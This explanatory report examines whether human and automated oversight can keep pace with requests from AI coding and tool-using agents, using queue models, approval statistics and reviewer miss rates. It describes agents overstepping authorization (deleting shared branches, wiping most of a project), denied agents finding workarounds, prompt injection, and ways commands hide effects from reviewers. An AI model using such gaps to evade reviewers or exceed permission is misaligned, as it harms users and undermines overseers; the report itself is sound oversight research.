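# Whether human oversight can keep pace with requests from autonomous AI agents

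## What there is to oversee, and how volume loads a reviewer

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses software tools to take actions over many steps, with little or no instruction between them. Agents write and run code, search files, send email and make payments. Human oversight of agents is the work people do to keep those actions within bounds. Much of it begins when an agent submits a request to do something that needs someone's permission or acceptance. One person can carefully judge a few dozen requests in an hour, while a modest fleet of agents can raise more than a thousand in the same time.

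*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop of planning, acting with the available tools and observing the result. The model only produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into actions and feeds the results back. A designer can also put a checkpoint in the harness that makes the agent wait for a person.

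### One task from instruction to finished action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs in a programmer's terminal. If the programmer types "fix the failing tests" (tests are small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should), the agent might take six steps, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. It runs the tests to see which ones fail, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. It does this through tool calls, in which the model writes a tool's name and inputs and the harness carries out the call.

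In the product's manual mode, the harness stops before every file edit and shell command (an instruction to the operating system). The programmer then sees an approval prompt, which holds the agent until a person allows or refuses that one action. This small repair raises at least three prompts, one for the edit and one each for the test runs before and after it. A repair that touches four files may raise six.

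If the programmer answers yes, the action runs. According to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, if the programmer answers no and adds a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and the agent carries on. If the programmer answers no without a comment, the turn ends. The programmer can also write an allow rule for a trusted command such as `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, so that only the edits need an answer.

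Some approval prompts matter far more than others because some actions are harder to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the programmer can undo a bad edit, but these copies can't reverse a change to a remote database.

Many agents outside programming reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other services. The MCP specification lets a model find and invoke tools on its own, and says there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a call. In standards writing, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, while "MUST", which the same page uses for the descriptive data in each request, marks a requirement. A developer can therefore comply with the standard and still build an agent that never asks a human for approval.

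### Four jobs under one name

Answering a prompt is only one part of oversight. Someone has to give the agent authority (delegation), and someone or something has to check who sent a request and whether the sender has the authority to make it (verification). Someone also has to judge whether the action is acceptable, and someone has to be able to withdraw the authority before it expires (revocation).

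In the test-fixing task, the programmer delegates by starting the agent in a project folder, which lets it use any command the programmer could run. The programmer judges each request when prompted, and revokes permission by pressing Escape or deleting an allow rule. Verification hardly matters while the agent and programmer share one terminal, but it becomes necessary when an agent requests data from another company's server, because that company can't see who is behind the agent.

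Computers handle most verification with signatures, certificates and tokens. A digital signature is a number that a program computes from a piece of data and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that data, and changing one character makes the check fail.

A certificate ties a public key to its holder's name until an expiry date. A certificate authority, an organization that vouches for who holds a key, signs the certificate.

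An access token is a string of data that a server issues after someone grants permission. A program then presents the token with each request. The token has an expiry time and a scope, which is the set of actions, resources and time that the grant covers. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, including someone who stole it.

A valid signature or token is no evidence that an action is wise. An agent with valid credentials can still ask to delete the wrong database. A computer verifies a signature in well under a millisecond, so verification can keep up with a growing number of requests using very little extra computing time, but a person must give attention to judging each request.

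*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes managing agents with existing identity standards. The main one is OAuth, a standard for issuing access tokens that MCP already uses. The draft is mostly a list of open questions, including how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf, and how to grant an agent the least authority it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The last question is probably the hardest, because somebody has to judge which actions a task requires before they can limit the agent to those actions.

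Reid and colleagues also distinguish authorisation from oversight, a term they use only for people's ability to see, interpret and interrupt what agents do. They describe a failure in which someone shuts down a supervising agent but the agents it launched keep running. Stopping an agent does not by itself withdraw the authority it has passed to other agents.

### Two error rates

A reviewer, whether a person or a program, can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions the reviewer lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions the reviewer stops. The false-alarm rate has a much larger denominator, because nearly everything an agent asks to do is harmless.

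Overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure of oversight when dangerous requests are rare. If 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous (the numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic), a reviewer with a 20% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate stops eight of them, along with about 100 harmless requests. About twelve of every thirteen refusals are then mistakes. A reviewer who approves everything without reading decides correctly 99.9% of the time but misses every dangerous request. A long run of uneventful approvals is therefore weak evidence that anyone was paying attention.

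### Too many actions, or actions too hard to judge

Researchers call the shortage of human judgment the problem of scalable oversight. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), which uses the example of an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, its designers would train it on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designers use signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, which the robot can satisfy by hiding the mess under a rug. The paper's main suggestion was to use the limited "oversight budget" on a small fraction of the robot's attempts, from which the system would learn which of the easier signals are reliable. One proposed experiment would reveal the true score on a random 10% of attempts.

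That proposal was about training and doesn't carry over directly to approving live actions. Leaving a training attempt unchecked does little harm because lessons from the checked ones apply to it too, but a live action, such as deleting a file, takes effect even if nobody checks it.

The 2016 problem was volume. Later work turned largely to the difficulty of supervising a system that may be better than its supervisors at the task. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces the oversight problem to both the cost of having humans evaluate AI behavior frequently and the complexity of that behavior. The two call for different remedies. A hundred reviewers could handle ten thousand simple file deletions that would overwhelm one, but they would all miss a flaw that no available expert can recognize.

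Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm people long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. They cite an OpenAI researcher who reports barely looking at raw code any more. In their own analysis of leading open-source AI projects, code output rose while human reviewers commented less per line. This evidence is persuasive for software, though the number of comments is only a rough measure of attention. They also write that they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, which is nearly right. A few papers from earlier in 2026 treat human review as a queue with limited capacity, but they mostly deal with how to ration that capacity.

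Difficulty feeds into volume as well, because a harder request takes longer to review.

### The arithmetic of load

A reviewer's load is the share of working time that incoming requests take up:

load = (requests per hour × review time in hours) ÷ number of reviewers

Suppose 100 agents each raise 12 requests an hour, and a reviewer needs 45 seconds for each request. Every hour, the agents then generate 1,200 requests, which take 15 hours to review. Keeping up would occupy 15 reviewers constantly, leaving no time for breaks or for a request that needs ten minutes.

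Delay sets in well before that point. The simplest queue model has one reviewer who takes requests in order, requests that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly around an average. A new request must wait for those ahead of it and then for its own review. On average, then, its time in the system equals the number of requests already there, plus one, times the review time. The number already there equals the arrival rate times the average time each one spends in the system. Putting the two together gives:

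mean time in the system = review time ÷ (1 − load)

| Load | Mean time in the system, in review times | At 45 seconds per review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 minutes |
| 80% | 5 | 3.75 minutes |
| 90% | 10 | 7.5 minutes |
| 95% | 20 | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 100 | 75 minutes |

At 45 seconds a request, one reviewer can clear 80 an hour. If the reviewer already receives 64 requests an hour, a single extra agent making 12 an hour raises the load from 80% to 95% and makes the delay four times as long.

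Reviewers do much better when they share one queue, because each request goes to whoever is free. With the 100 agents above, adding a sixteenth reviewer cuts the mean wait before review to about 33 seconds. But each of the sixteen then spends 56 minutes of every hour judging requests, and five more agents would raise the mean wait to nearly three minutes.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, applies this shared-queue model to escalations, the requests that an automated system passes up to a person. An escalation is too late to be useful if it waits until the action can no longer be undone. The paper therefore treats having a human in the loop as "a measurable property of the queueing system". If the queue is overloaded, the options it gives are to add operators, change the rule that sends actions to them, block a class of actions outright, or refuse by default.

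The effect of overload depends on whether agents keep working while they wait for approval. If they do, ten reviewers facing 1,200 requests an hour clear 800 and fall another 400 behind every hour. If each of the 100 agents stops until its request is answered, the backlog can never exceed 100 requests. The agents slow to the reviewers' pace, each making about eight requests an hour instead of twelve. This is safe but expensive, so whoever pays for the agents always has a reason to want quicker answers.

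Checking each request more carefully makes the queue worse. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a person checking AI drafts, where each extra minute of checking removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk that an error escapes. The best checking time then grows only with the logarithm of the perceived risk, so each doubling of the risk adds the same number of minutes. When the perceived risk is below a threshold that depends on how scarce the reviewer's time is, the best choice is not to check at all. Approving requests unchecked can therefore be a sensible response to a crowded queue, separate from approval fatigue, the decline in attention as prompts accumulate. But because the rule uses perceived risk, a dangerous request that looks routine also goes unchecked.

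### How fast the requests are growing

The number of requests is changing faster than any other quantity in the load formula. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users through MCP reached 98 times their January level by August, and more than doubled during August. One instruction often produces several calls. For example, an agent asked to help prepare for a meeting may search a calendar, recent messages, related emails and shared documents.

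The figure overstates the growth in work for reviewers. OpenAI was expanding ChatGPT's connections to outside tools at the time, and many calls only read data and may need no one's permission. Other measures also show growth. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, processed nearly 25 times as much text in October 2026 as in January. Accounts that OpenRouter classes as agentic produced 76% of the October volume, up from 8% a year earlier.

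The stakes of individual calls are changing too. The number of MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later, according to UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute. Many handle cryptocurrency payments, which may be impossible to reverse.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that if demand for review grows at a steady compound rate while reviewers' hours stay capped, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of demand that gets reviewed falls towards zero at the same rate. On the ChatGPT figures, a staff able to check every call in January could check about 1% of August's calls. Checking them all would have required increasing the staff from 15 reviewers to 1,470. The paper recommends setting the cap openly because this turns "an invisible collapse of review quality into an explicit allocation problem",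 so an organization at least knows which requests nobody reviewed.

### What can give way

An overloaded organization can hire more reviewers, speed up each review, cut the number of requests, or make decisions in advance. Hiring works, but its cost rises in proportion to the number of requests.

Reid and colleagues suggest software that searches and summarizes the record of what agents did, which could save reviewers time without making them less careful. But reviewers also get faster when they stop reading, so approvals per hour can't show whether they are still reviewing carefully. To measure the miss rate, Reid and colleagues would plant known-bad requests in the stream and count how many the reviewers catch. They would also set a maximum load per reviewer and pause low-priority agents when requests exceed it.

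Designers can cut requests by letting agents take reversible, low-risk actions without asking. If this removes nine in ten of the 1,200 hourly requests, the remaining 120 take an hour and a half to review, which two reviewers can manage comfortably. But if requests then grew at the pace of the ChatGPT figures, they would increase tenfold and return to 1,200 an hour in about three and a half months.

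When a programmer decides in advance, as with the allow rule for `npm test`, one decision covers every later test run, so the human effort doesn't grow with the number of actions. But the programmer decides without seeing each case. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's settings file names, so an agent with permission to edit that file can change what the approved command does.

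## Permission prompts in coding agents

Claude Code is the best-measured case of people approving an agent's actions one at a time, because Anthropic counts how users answer its approval prompts and has published some of the totals. But Claude Code now relies less on this kind of approval. Until August 2026, new sessions started in manual mode unless the user had chosen another mode. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode, where an automated reviewer judges actions instead of the user.

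### What the user sees

Manual mode requires approval for file edits, shell commands, and most actions that reach the network. Read-only commands on a built-in list run without a prompt, including `ls`, which lists files, and `grep`, which searches them. According to Anthropic, a command longer than 10,000 characters always triggers a prompt, and the program also prompts the user when it can't fully parse a command. The user therefore has to review the commands that are hardest for software to analyze.

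The prompt for a shell command contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user usually has four choices: yes; yes, and don't ask again for similar commands; yes, and switch to auto mode; or no. Three of the four run the command, and two of those also reduce the number of later prompts. For shell commands, "don't ask again" saves a rule that applies to every future session in the same repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history). Permission to edit files expires when the session ends.

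### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. But users reject 39% of the plans they are shown in plan mode, where the agent studies the code, writes a proposal and waits for approval before it edits anything.

Many users also reduce the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule by hand that lets shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% with rules for interpreters such as `python`. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule that allows every `python` command also lets the agent delete files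 or send data elsewhere. If both figures are shares of all active users, nearly all users who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

The 97% figure covers only the prompts that users see. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which skips nearly all prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Anthropic takes such a high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate can't establish it. If *d* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

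refusal rate = *d* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *d*) × *f*

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who catches every dangerous request and refuses 2.9% of the harmless ones has the same 3% refusal rate as a reviewer who catches none and refuses 3.0% of the harmless ones. Almost all of these refusals are of requests that the user disliked for reasons other than danger, so the refusal rate carries almost no information about how many dangerous requests are missed. The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% is also weak evidence, because agents improved and the user base grew quickly over the same period.

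*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) asked 107 practitioners about permission prompts. In response, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had grown less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful review defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

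Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to take much more care when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for everyone else was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the percentages won't hold for developers in general, but people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness.

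### One dangerous command per session

For the August post, Anthropic directly measured how often people miss dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

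The testers refused 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer stopped 800 commands that the tester had approved, while the tester stopped six that it allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
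| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having a person check the commands that the automated reviewer let through would have added very little. Testers stopped about 5% of the 116 commands it let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The reviewer and a person together would have caught 89.6%. Their errors overlapped more than chance would predict, probably because the commands that the reviewer let through also looked harmless to people.

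The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest measurement of approval fatigue in coding agents so far, but fatigue accounts for the smaller part of the failure, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the rate may have dropped because the testers who reached 50 prompts had been clicking fastest from the start.

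The 13.6% figure is probably too low for programmers working on their own projects. The testers had no files of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that nothing in a vendor's practice environment could do real harm, so they had less reason to be careful. Being evaluated should have made them more careful, but that effect was probably weaker.

Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it sells the replacement and advertises that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Its post doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The comparison also leaves out the harmless requests that each side stopped, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. In its earlier account, Anthropic conceded that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone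 who carefully approves every action by hand. The experiment measured how people typically respond to prompts, and careful review of a few high-stakes actions may well do better.

Even so, it is hard to imagine a bias large enough to reverse the result, since the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the automated reviewer. Simon Willison, a software developer who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepted the finding about people. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wrote that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will clearly not produce safe behavior, but he noted that the automated reviewer still let 11% through.

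Anthropic's data from real work support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An action counted as severe if it was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. But users chose their own mode, a model did the grading, and rates among flagged sessions are weak evidence of the rates across all sessions.

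People performed much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The 34 participants who had to approve every action saw 18 prompts, and in seven of them the assistant went beyond its task, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of the overreach and approved 94% of the actions the task required. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each prompt.

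Several things made this test easier than the one with coders. Each prompt described the action in plain language and included the data, recipient or amount involved. The session was short, and more than a third of the requests were objectionable, so participants had good reason to keep checking. Some of the overreach was also mild. Nearly nine in ten participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only one in five let it announce publicly that the user was traveling.

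Removing nearly half the prompts did not visibly help participants in Yan's second group block overreach. A model automatically approved eight harmless actions and left ten for the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, 50% longer than the first group, but blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the first group. The groups were small, so the difference in blocking may be noise, and the result may not hold when there are more than 18 prompts to begin with.

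### Rare targets

Psychologists have studied a similar failure for decades in people who look for rare things in pictures, such as weapons in luggage or tumors in X-rays. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Radiologists and airport security officers show the same pattern despite their training. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites real-world miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

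The standard explanation comes from signal detection theory, which separates a searcher's ability to tell targets from other things (sensitivity) from the amount of evidence the searcher demands before reporting a target (the criterion). With *z* as the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve:

sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

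*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across this research, rarity consistently changes mainly the criterion, which is how much evidence searchers need before they report a target, and leaves sensitivity, their ability to tell targets from other items, largely unchanged. Suppose a searcher starts with 7% misses and 7% false alarms. If sensitivity stays fixed and the searcher demands more evidence until misses reach 30%, false alarms fall to about 0.8%. When targets are rare, this reduces the total number of errors, and it is a bad trade only because missing a bomb is so much worse than opening a harmless suitcase.

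Feedback seems to strengthen the shift. Caruso and colleagues review several experiments in which searchers became much more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told after each picture whether they had been right than when they were told nothing. A programmer gets a rough version of this feedback all day, because nearly every approved command runs without incident. The programmer may not discover the occasional bad approval for weeks.

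Older vigilance experiments are a weaker comparison, because their signals were brief and a moment's inattention was enough to miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes this distinction for medical scans, which stay on the screen until the reader moves on. An approval prompt also stays on the screen. The testers in Anthropic's study had time to read the command, but most evidently spent it on something else. Programmers also answer prompts in the middle of another task, whereas a screener's whole job is searching, which may partly explain why the testers did so much worse than the searchers in Wolfe's laboratory.

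Most attempts to fix the problem in visual search have failed, including forced delays and eye trackers that show people which parts of a picture they haven't looked at. Adding searches with known targets does work, within limits. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Mixing in extra displays that contained a known T, followed by feedback, raised the detection rate on the regular displays with almost no false alarms. Airports already do something similar by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage.

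In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Becker and colleagues attribute this to people coming to believe that the kind of target they are shown is common. If reviewers were tested with planted requests, as Reid and colleagues proposed, a stream of fake deletion commands might well make them better at spotting deletions but just as likely to approve a command that leaks a password.

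### Commands that hide their effects

Even a fully attentive person would miss some dangerous requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging or leaking files or having flaws that would let them do so. The reports cover 13 coding agents, most often Claude Code.

Failures of user review contributed to the problems described in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, often in "YOLO mode", which means running an agent with its permission prompts off. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. Six reports involved both failures. One user turned off delete protection in the coding agent Cursor so that it could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

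The 80 cases don't show how much risk bypassing adds. People write about losing their files but mostly not about a prompt that saved them, and nobody knows how many sessions of each kind took place. User review was also the least common of the three sources of failure Zhong and colleagues identify. The model contributed to 168 reports and the harness to 218.

The 31 uninformative prompts are more instructive because they show that a reviewer can read a prompt carefully and still approve a harmful command. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine but, like one for `npm test`, doesn't show the script that will run. In another example, an agent runs `cargo build`, which compiles a program, on a project that includes a malicious component, and the build reads the user's login key. Telling reviewers to slow down or showing them fewer prompts can't fix this, because the prompts leave out the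 information they need.

Zhong and colleagues propose having users review the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. Their system, YoloFS, sets an agent's file changes aside until the user accepts them at the end, and interrupts earlier only for sensitive access such as reading a login key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the damaging changes were still set aside for the user's final review. The method can't undo a sent email or a payment.

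### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users of Claude Code have chosen to rely less on permission prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions, reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among fairly new users to around 9% among experienced ones. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

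Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it counts against the view that people who turn off prompts have stopped paying attention. Another possible explanation, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have always differed from those who gave up after 20.

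Users mostly interrupt to help get the task done. In 32% of cases they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five most common reasons. The higher interruption rate is therefore decent evidence that people are watching, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a harmful command.

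A person watching an agent may also be too late to stop some actions. A deletion can finish in less than a second, before anyone has read the line reporting it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that share held for the 100 agents in the previous section's example, about ten of their 1,200 hourly requests would need a decision beforehand. One person could spend several minutes on each, if there were a reliable way to identify them.

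### Why plans get more scrutiny than commands

Users reject plans 13 times as often as single actions, but part of this gap would exist even if they read both with equal care. To reject a plan, the user chooses "No, keep planning" and then tells the agent what to change, so a rejection may be a routine request for revision rather than a sign that the plan was dangerous. A plan also contains many choices that a user might dislike, while a command usually contains one.

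The rest probably comes from what the reader has to understand to judge each one. A plan is ordinary prose about a goal that the user set and understands. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues mostly watched for problems at this level. When asked why they step in, 65% cited an agent misunderstanding the task or heading the wrong way, 51% cited changes beyond what they had requested, and only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. To judge a command, the user has to work out what the shell syntax will do, often without seeing the files that determine the result.

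Refusing a command also tends to disrupt more work than refusing a plan, which arrives once, before the agent has built anything. A command may be the fortieth of the afternoon, and refusing it stalls work already under way. The meaning of a refusal can also be unclear. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach, since an agent that receives only a "no" may look for another way to do the same thing.

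A user can review an agent's plan carefully and still not know which commands it will run. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A plan to "clean up old branches" would have looked sensible. In Claude Code today, the first option Anthropic lists for approving a plan is "Yes, and use auto mode". A user who chooses it may see none of the commands that carry out the plan.

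## Automated reviewers in Codex and Claude Code

When a programmer approves a plan in Claude Code and switches to auto mode, a second model decides whether the riskier commands may run. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Anthropic and OpenAI built these reviewers because users who tired of approval prompts were turning them off or writing very broad allow rules. The two reviewers differ mainly in which actions they check and what they can read.

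### How Codex handles a request

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a program can change and whether it can use the network. By default, the agent can read files, edit the project folder and run local commands, but it can't go online. If it needs to download a missing software package while fixing a failing test, the sandbox blocks the download and the agent asks for permission to proceed outside the sandbox's limits.

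OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a page of the Codex documentation, describes how Codex can send an approval request to a separate agent instead of stopping for the user. This reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should run. It receives a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the working agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action. It doesn't receive the working agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks but rarely does.

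If the reviewer denies a request, Codex passes the reviewer's reason to the working agent. It also tells the agent to find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user, and not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer also checks. The reviewer can deny the retry if the policy, which an employer may have written, doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

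*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI separated the reviewer from the working agent. OpenAI optimizes the working agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat a boundary as one more obstacle. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found another way to continue, and the other three reached the user. In manual mode, the user would have faced all 720 requests.

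These ratios, and much of the safety, depend on where an organization draws the sandbox's boundary. Auto-review judges only requests to cross that boundary, so an agent can overwrite good source code in the project folder without triggering a review.

### How Claude Code handles a request

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, according to Anthropic's account of building the feature. The first covers a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those that read and search files, and any actions allowed by the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows every `python` command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. The second tier covers edits to files inside the project, which run without review because the programmer can inspect and undo them later. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model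 that labels each action as acceptable or not. This third tier includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and launching subagents (agents that do part of the main agent's work).

Anthropic's classifier has two stages. The first outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a few need this careful reasoning.

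Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and the outputs of its tools. The explanations could mislead the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. Tool outputs are the usual route for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file to redirect an agent that reads it. A separate program scans those outputs and warns the agent about suspicious text.

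When Anthropic put the explanations and outputs back, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. Removing the user's messages along with the explanations and outputs lowered the miss rate further, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, receives tool outputs and the agent's visible updates. This context can show where a file name or job number came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to planted text.

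Subagents need a separate check because the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task the user never wanted would appear fully authorized. The classifier therefore examines the task before the main agent delegates it and can refuse it. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, in case planted text redirected it. At this point, the classifier can only attach a warning to the results.

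As in Codex, an agent whose request is denied receives the reason and tries something safer. After three consecutive denials, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, as in a scheduled job, it ends the process.

This lets the agent recover from a mistaken denial without human help, but it also gives a misguided agent several chances. If a third denial stops the agent, and each attempt at the same harmful outcome has an independent 11% chance of getting past the reviewer, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 30% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower if the reviewer refuses every variant of an action for the same reason, or higher if the agent learns from each refusal.

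### What the companies measured

OpenAI and Anthropic each tested their reviewers on collections of dangerous actions. OpenAI reports recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops. Its 90.3% recall on overeager actions, for example, means a miss rate of 9.7%.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
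| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections, three kinds of attack | 0.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections, all kinds | 9.8% |

The 17% is the only figure in the table that comes from real behavior. It is based on about nine misses out of 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out anything that nobody noticed.

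OpenAI's miss rate for prompt injection is fourteen times higher when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed these attacks because they weren't serious enough to stop, and that researchers often agreed. That may well be right, but then part of the miss rate reflects people's judgments about how serious an attack must be before the reviewer should block it.

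False alarms are much rarer. Claude Code's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, while its first stage alone blocked 8.5%. Codex's reviewer denied 0.9% of real requests that OpenAI's own users had approved. OpenAI counts these denials as errors, but some may have been correct, since people approve almost everything.

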